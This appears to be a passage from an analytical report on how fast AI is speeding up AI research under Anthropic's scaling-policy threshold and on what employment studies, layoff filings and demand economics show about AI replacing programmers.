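Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI (Anthropic, 2023). The version that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for AI speeding up AI research, based on the pace of progress instead of a share of tasks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed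 much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI doing the research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

With this measure, nobody has to decide what counts as a task, how long coding used to take or whether a line of code was worth writing. If agents produce huge amounts of useless code, the models don't improve any faster, so the measure doesn't change. But it is hard to measure "capabilities" and to work out what caused a change in them.

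Kwa quotes Anthropic as saying in April 2026 that it was "well short of" such a doubling. By August, its public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

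METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving is based on a version of Epoch's index of overall ability. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

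As with percentages, gaining twice as many points a year on an index means twice the progress only if each point represents the same amount of progress, and nobody can be sure that it does. The choice of baseline also matters. METR compared the past year with a period that ran until October 2025, when AI may already have been writing about half of Anthropic's merged code. If AI was already speeding up research by then, the comparison understates how much faster research is going than it would without AI.

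According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic published a report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. In it, the company judged with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. The next day, it told investors in a filing that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true because the policy covers expected as well as observed progress.

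Some outsiders think Anthropic was too slow. Cotra reads METR's report as showing the company had already crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects to the decision not to apply it to the new model. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, is some reason to doubt that view.

A doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rule suggested by Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to

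(researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With computing power held constant, the pace of research doubles when researchers work about 3.5 times as fast. Kwa thinks this would require AI to automate more than 90% of coding. His central result, that researchers work 2.8 times as fast, would make research 1.8 times as fast.

Other estimates are higher. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guessed that researchers would need to be about 5 times as fast, and he read the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about 8 times. Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times at the start of an acceleration. She thinks it may be around 10 by now, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner and researchers need more and more help to keep the same pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain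 of about 12 times, but their self-reports have been unreliable before.

Researchers could be from 3.5 to 10 times as fast when progress doubles, depending on the model. Anthropic can avoid that uncertainty by measuring progress directly, but its threshold doesn't count acceleration from more computing power. Kwa calculates that if computing power grew eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as fast, AI research could be moving 5.1 times as fast by the time the threshold was reached.

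## Checking whether jobs have been replaced

A team that needs half as many hours for each feature can build twice as many features with the same people, or the same number with half the people. Measured replacement, the share of human work or jobs that AI has displaced, depends on which option employers choose. Nobody can observe it directly, because it is the gap between the number of people working now and the number who would be working without AI. Researchers have to estimate the second number, and they disagree mostly about how to do it.

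### Employment against a no-AI path

*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), by two economists at the US Federal Reserve, compares the employment of "coders" with its trend before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It uses the government's monthly household survey and defines coders as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, including database administrators and some scientists as well as programmers and developers. These occupations have about 5.7 million jobs, or 3.7% of US employment. Coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 1% a year afterwards.

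The slowdown could have come from the industries coders work in, rather than from AI. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates began to rise in March 2022. Crane and Soto therefore estimated how coder employment would have grown if coders had stayed a constant share of the workforce in each industry. Suppose 60% of coders work in software firms, where the rest of the staff grows by 2% a year, and 40% work in banks, where it grows by 1%. The expected growth is then

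0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 1% = 1.6% a year.

If the number of coders actually falls by 1.4%, something that affects coders in particular has reduced their growth by 3 percentage points.

In the real data, coders were falling behind this path by about 1 point a year before ChatGPT and about 4 points a year afterwards. The difference of roughly 3 points a year is the paper's main result, and it adds up to about 500,000 jobs over three years. Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, because many of the people who would have held them found other work, some of it in jobs that now involve more coding.

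The result holds up in some important checks. Occupations with little exposure to AI mostly showed no similar change. Coders also fell behind in industries that employ few of them, where a 2022 tax change that made software development more expensive should have mattered less. But when Crane and Soto made their group of coders about a quarter larger or smaller, around half of the estimates were no longer statistically significant. The timing is also unclear. The gap widened noticeably only in mid-2024, which would fit if firms waited to see how good the tools became, but the turning point estimated statistically was June 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

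Their method also doesn't account for coding jobs that AI could create by making software cheaper. If software firms grow as a result, the rest of their staff grows too, which raises the employment path that coders are compared with. Crane and Soto's own example of bank tellers illustrates the problem. Cash machines took over much of the tellers' work, but the number of tellers stayed roughly flat from 1980, partly because cheaper branches encouraged banks to open more of them. By this method, tellers suffered a severe loss, because there would have been many more of them if they had kept their share of a growing industry. The 3 points could likewise overstate how much AI has reduced the number of coders, or even hide an increase.

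The paper dates from March 2026, only a few months after agents became reliable enough for much professional work, so it mainly describes the effects of earlier tools. Chen and Stratton's study of firms that adopted agents doesn't settle the question either, because its estimate for engineers is too imprecise.

### Hiring by age

A firm that needs fewer engineers doesn't have to lay any off. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that layoffs require severance pay, damage morale and remove knowledge that experienced staff need to use AI well. If 12% of a firm's engineers leave each year and it hires nobody, it will have 30% fewer engineers in a little under three years. Counting layoffs would miss this reduction. The people most affected would be those looking for their first job.

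Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this pattern in records from the payroll company ADP, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month at a fixed set of firms. They used ratings by Eloundou and colleagues to sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. In July 2025, this gap was 15%.

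Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still rose about 4%, compared with 6% across the whole sample. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them. They were no more likely than before to leave or lose their jobs.

These figures cover receptionists and accountants as well as people who write software. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reported from the first version of the study that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. That is a fall in employment, while the 19% is a shortfall relative to other jobs.

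When Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, the result for young workers hardly changes. A slump in technology hiring therefore can't be the whole explanation, although it may have made things worse for young developers. More recent data on job advertisements suggest that demand is returning mainly for experienced people. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 15% rise in US software listings in October, led by senior and AI-related roles. Listings are weaker evidence than payrolls, because employers can now use AI to write more advertisements for jobs they're in no hurry to fill.

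The best evidence that AI is involved comes from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude. A one-standard-deviation increase in that kind of use was associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth at ages 22 to 25, and this association weakened steadily with age. Occupations where people mostly work together with Claude had no similar decline. A rise in interest rates would not easily explain this pattern.

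Some critics, including Iscenko and Millet (2026), have pointed to interest rates as another explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. The gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI barely changed. It is about 18 points for young workers, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. This response isn't conclusive, because the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms.

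Education is a more serious problem for the study. When the researchers adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap falls to 9 points. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case the smaller number is a better guide to AI's effect. But AI may also be best at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

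Some of the fall also reflects the end of a boom. Young workers in exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, and by mid-2026 their relative position had fallen about 30 points from its peak. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 of those points to a return to the pre-pandemic level; the other 17 are a further fall below that level.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national survey run by the government. The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. The comparison therefore casts more doubt on the claim about the whole economy than on the claim about office work such as programming.

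Recent graduates as a whole still seem to be finding work. TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) describes a paper by Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu, who found that unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3% in the summer of 2026, up from 6.3% in 2022 but down from 7.8% in 2024. Both this and the payroll results can be true, because a computer science graduate who gives up on programming and becomes a sales manager counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data but is missing from the software jobs in ADP's.

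Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured what AI caused. That caution seems right. AI is probably one reason fewer young people are getting jobs in exposed occupations, but nobody has shown how large its effect is.

### Layoff notices and announcements

US employers have to file a notice before many mass layoffs. In March 2025, New York's labour department added a checkbox to its form for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year and none ticked the box, according to the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor asked the department again in late May and learned that one company, Nespresso, had ticked it. Its notice covered 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers, or roughly 0.2%.

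The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that companies publicly announce, by the reason employers give. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 figure was 21% of all announced cuts. In November, the employers citing AI included insurers and makers of consumer products, so the total is not a count of programmers.

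The two percentages differ by a factor of about 100. Employers' incentives are a more likely explanation for most of the gap than the differences in place and period. A company that ticks the box on New York's form risks bad publicity, and the form doesn't make clear whether an answer is compulsory or whether AI has to be the only cause. When a company announces layoffs to investors, citing AI makes them sound planned. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 59% of US hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because it was received better than citing financial problems.

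Some well-known cases fit that explanation. Jack Dorsey credited AI when the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs in February, but Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap's chief executive also cited AI for about 1,000 job cuts in April, after an activist investor had demanded savings. When the press linked 3,000 job cuts at Intuit to its deals with AI companies, its chief executive denied that the cuts had anything to do with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor found a similar mismatch in every story of AI-driven software layoffs they examined.

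The two counts are good evidence that announcements exaggerate AI's role. But the true figure could be far from 0.2%, and neither count includes jobs that firms decided not to advertise.

New laws may improve the filings. In October, Connecticut began requiring employers to disclose AI-related layoffs, and California will follow in July 2027. California will also publish statewide totals every quarter, Giella reports. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) explains that the state's rule applies when AI or other automated technology causes the layoff. Employers will therefore still have to judge the cause, and a firm with falling sales and a new coding agent could attribute its layoffs to either.

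### Cuts made in anticipation

Surveys of executives can separate job cuts made because of AI already in use from cuts made in anticipation of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor quote a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world. Only 2% had made large cuts in headcount because of AI they were already using. Another 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and 39% had made smaller ones for the same reason. These are shares of executives across many industries, so they can't be converted into a number of jobs lost, either overall or in programming.

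Narayanan and Kapoor take the tenfold gap as a sign that executives have fallen for misleading stories about AI. The gap also makes replacement harder to measure. If an employer cuts a programmer's job because it expects agents to do the work next year, the programmer has lost the job because of AI, even if no agent can do the work yet. The loss would appear in employment data, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that AI had taken over the work.

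The same problem affects the Federal Reserve result. Crane and Soto note that a firm that expects AI to replace labour soon may stop hiring before it has become any more productive. In that case, the fall in hiring reflects what managers believe about AI, and they may be wrong. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue (Angelo, 2026). About 80% reported cutting staff, but the cuts weren't linked to higher returns.

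Researchers could learn more by checking what happened to the work after job cuts. If a company cuts a fifth of its engineers and still ships the same software at the same quality a year later, AI may well have replaced them. If the company ships less or hires people back, AI probably hasn't replaced them.

### When productivity doubles

Even when AI takes over a large share of the work, employment can rise or fall. Which happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. When *e* is 1.5, a 1% fall in price raises purchases by about 1.5%.

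Suppose AI doubles what each engineer produces and the price of software falls by half. Customers then buy 2^*e* times as much software. Each unit takes half the labour it used to, so employment is multiplied by

2^*e* / 2 = 2^(*e*−1).

| Price elasticity *e* | Software bought | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | −29% |
| 1 | 2 times as much | none |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | +41% |
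| 2 | 4 times as much | +100% |

If AI takes over half of the old working hours and nobody has to check its work, productivity doubles, and the number of jobs can either fall by 29% or rise by 41%. With 90% automated, productivity rises tenfold, and the two results become a 68% fall and a 216% rise. More automation makes the effect larger without changing its direction, until AI does everything and additional sales no longer create any work for people.

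The calculation may overstate employment, because prices may not fall as far as labour costs. If wages make up 60% of the price and other costs stay the same, doubling productivity lowers the price by only 30%. With *e* at 1.5, employment then falls by 15% instead of rising by 41%, and *e* has to be above about 1.9 to prevent any loss. If firms keep the whole saving as profit, the price doesn't change and employment halves.

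Nobody has a good measurement of *e* for software made with agents. Narayanan and Kapoor think *e* is high. They contrast software with food, where people can eat only so much, so machines drastically cut farm employment. They say the amount of software in the world has grown about a millionfold and that a modern car contains about a hundred million lines of code. They also expect people to commission many small programs that weren't worth paying for before.

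That history is encouraging, but demand surely varies between kinds of software. A company needs only one payroll system, however cheap a second one becomes. Demirer and colleagues found a surge in new phone apps, but it attracted no additional use in the first three months, so at least that market may be close to full. Crane and Soto think demand is more likely to be elastic in the long run, once businesses have had time to develop new products. Programming jobs could therefore decline for some years before recovering, and the recovery would do little to help people who had already left the profession.

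### Deciding, delivering and the January forecast

In addition to their argument about demand, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has already compressed most of the execution, the middle layer of software work, so even instant and perfect coding would change little from here. People still decide what to build because that depends on users, markets, regulation and a company's priorities. Once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use it, so firms have to compete on harder decisions that still need people. After the execution, someone has to answer for what the team delivers, and liability law already enforces some of that. Both jobs require engineers to understand the system deeply, which takes time.

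They compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the lifting. The comparison explains why some engineers would still be needed, but not how many. One crane operator moves loads that once took a large crew. If one engineer could be accountable for work that used to take ten, the legal requirement would be met and the other nine would need other work. The need for accountability is therefore a stronger reason to expect the occupation to survive than to expect the number of jobs to hold steady. That number depends mainly on how much more software customers buy.

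Amodei and Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, expect AI to take over much more than the middle. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei said that models might be six to twelve months away from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do end to end. Soon afterwards, Cherny argued that coding was largely solved and that the job title "software engineer" would start to disappear that year. Both work for a company that sells coding agents, but they also see new models before outsiders do.

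Their case rests on how quickly agents have taken on work that people expected to stay human. Agents now do a good deal of testing and maintenance, which belong to the delivery layer. This is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that little of the middle layer is left to compress, because an agent that needs fewer corrections frees time in all three layers.

The forecast's window opened in July 2026 and closes in January 2027. The best models still fail about half of FrontierCode's tasks, so AI is very unlikely to do "all" of the work by then. "Most" is easier to defend at Anthropic, where Claude writes over 90% of the code, but writing code is only part of the end-to-end work.

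So the forecast looks unlikely to come true on time, at least for the profession as a whole. Amodei did say "might", and his earlier forecast about lines of code came true at his own company less than a year late. If this one is similarly late, most engineers and computer science students will still have far less time than they have planned for. Even then, the question of jobs would remain open, because Amodei placed a 90% fall in demand for engineers at a later stage than the automation of their current tasks.

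### Choosing a yardstick

People who want to judge AI by measured replacement can argue that employment data already include everything the other estimates leave out. If agents make costly mistakes, customers insist on a human reviewer, or cheap software creates new work, that affects how many people employers pay, so researchers don't have to model it. Estimates of what machines could do have also been poor forecasts of jobs, as Frey and Osborne's list of 37 occupations showed.

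The drawback is that a decline may have been under way for years before researchers are confident of it. Firms take time to adopt a tool, then let staff numbers shrink as people leave, and surveys need many months of data to distinguish a real fall from noise. Researchers also have to separate the effect of AI from those of interest rates, taxes, the end of the pandemic boom and managers' expectations, which they have only partly managed to do.

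Steady employment can also be falsely reassuring. If demand is elastic, jobs can grow while AI takes over most of the old work, and employment may fall steeply only when automation is nearly complete, as in Amodei's farming comparison.

Capability estimates can provide early warning of job losses. A student choosing a degree in 2026 will look for work around 2030, and a government that wants to retrain workers needs to start before they lose their jobs. For them, the rapid rise in the length of tasks that agents can finish is more useful than last year's employment figure. But to forecast jobs from it, they have to make assumptions about cost, adoption, regulation and demand, and a mistake in any of these can make the forecast useless even if the capability estimate is correct.

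Employment is therefore the right measure of whether AI has replaced programmers, and a high test score can't substitute for it. Capability deserves more weight when planning several years ahead, provided the forecaster states what else has to happen for AI to replace programmers, and by when. Hiring of young developers is a useful intermediate measure because it responds sooner than total employment and, unlike test scores, reflects what firms do.

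Both sides could also say in advance what would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be seriously weakened if, over several years, companies kept selling more software while paying for fewer hours of human work to make it. Amodei's argument would be seriously weakened if agents could reliably complete whole projects and, years later, companies were still hiring as many engineers as before to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result.
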